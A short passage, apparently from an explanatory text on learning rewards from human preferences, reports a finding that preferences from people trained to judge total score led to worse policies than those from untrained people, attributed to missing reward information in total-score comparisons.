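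Choices that matched the model more closely did not always lead to better policies. In the original game, the standard fit produced worse policies with answers from people trained to judge total score than with answers from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that total-score comparisons cannot provide some information about the reward.
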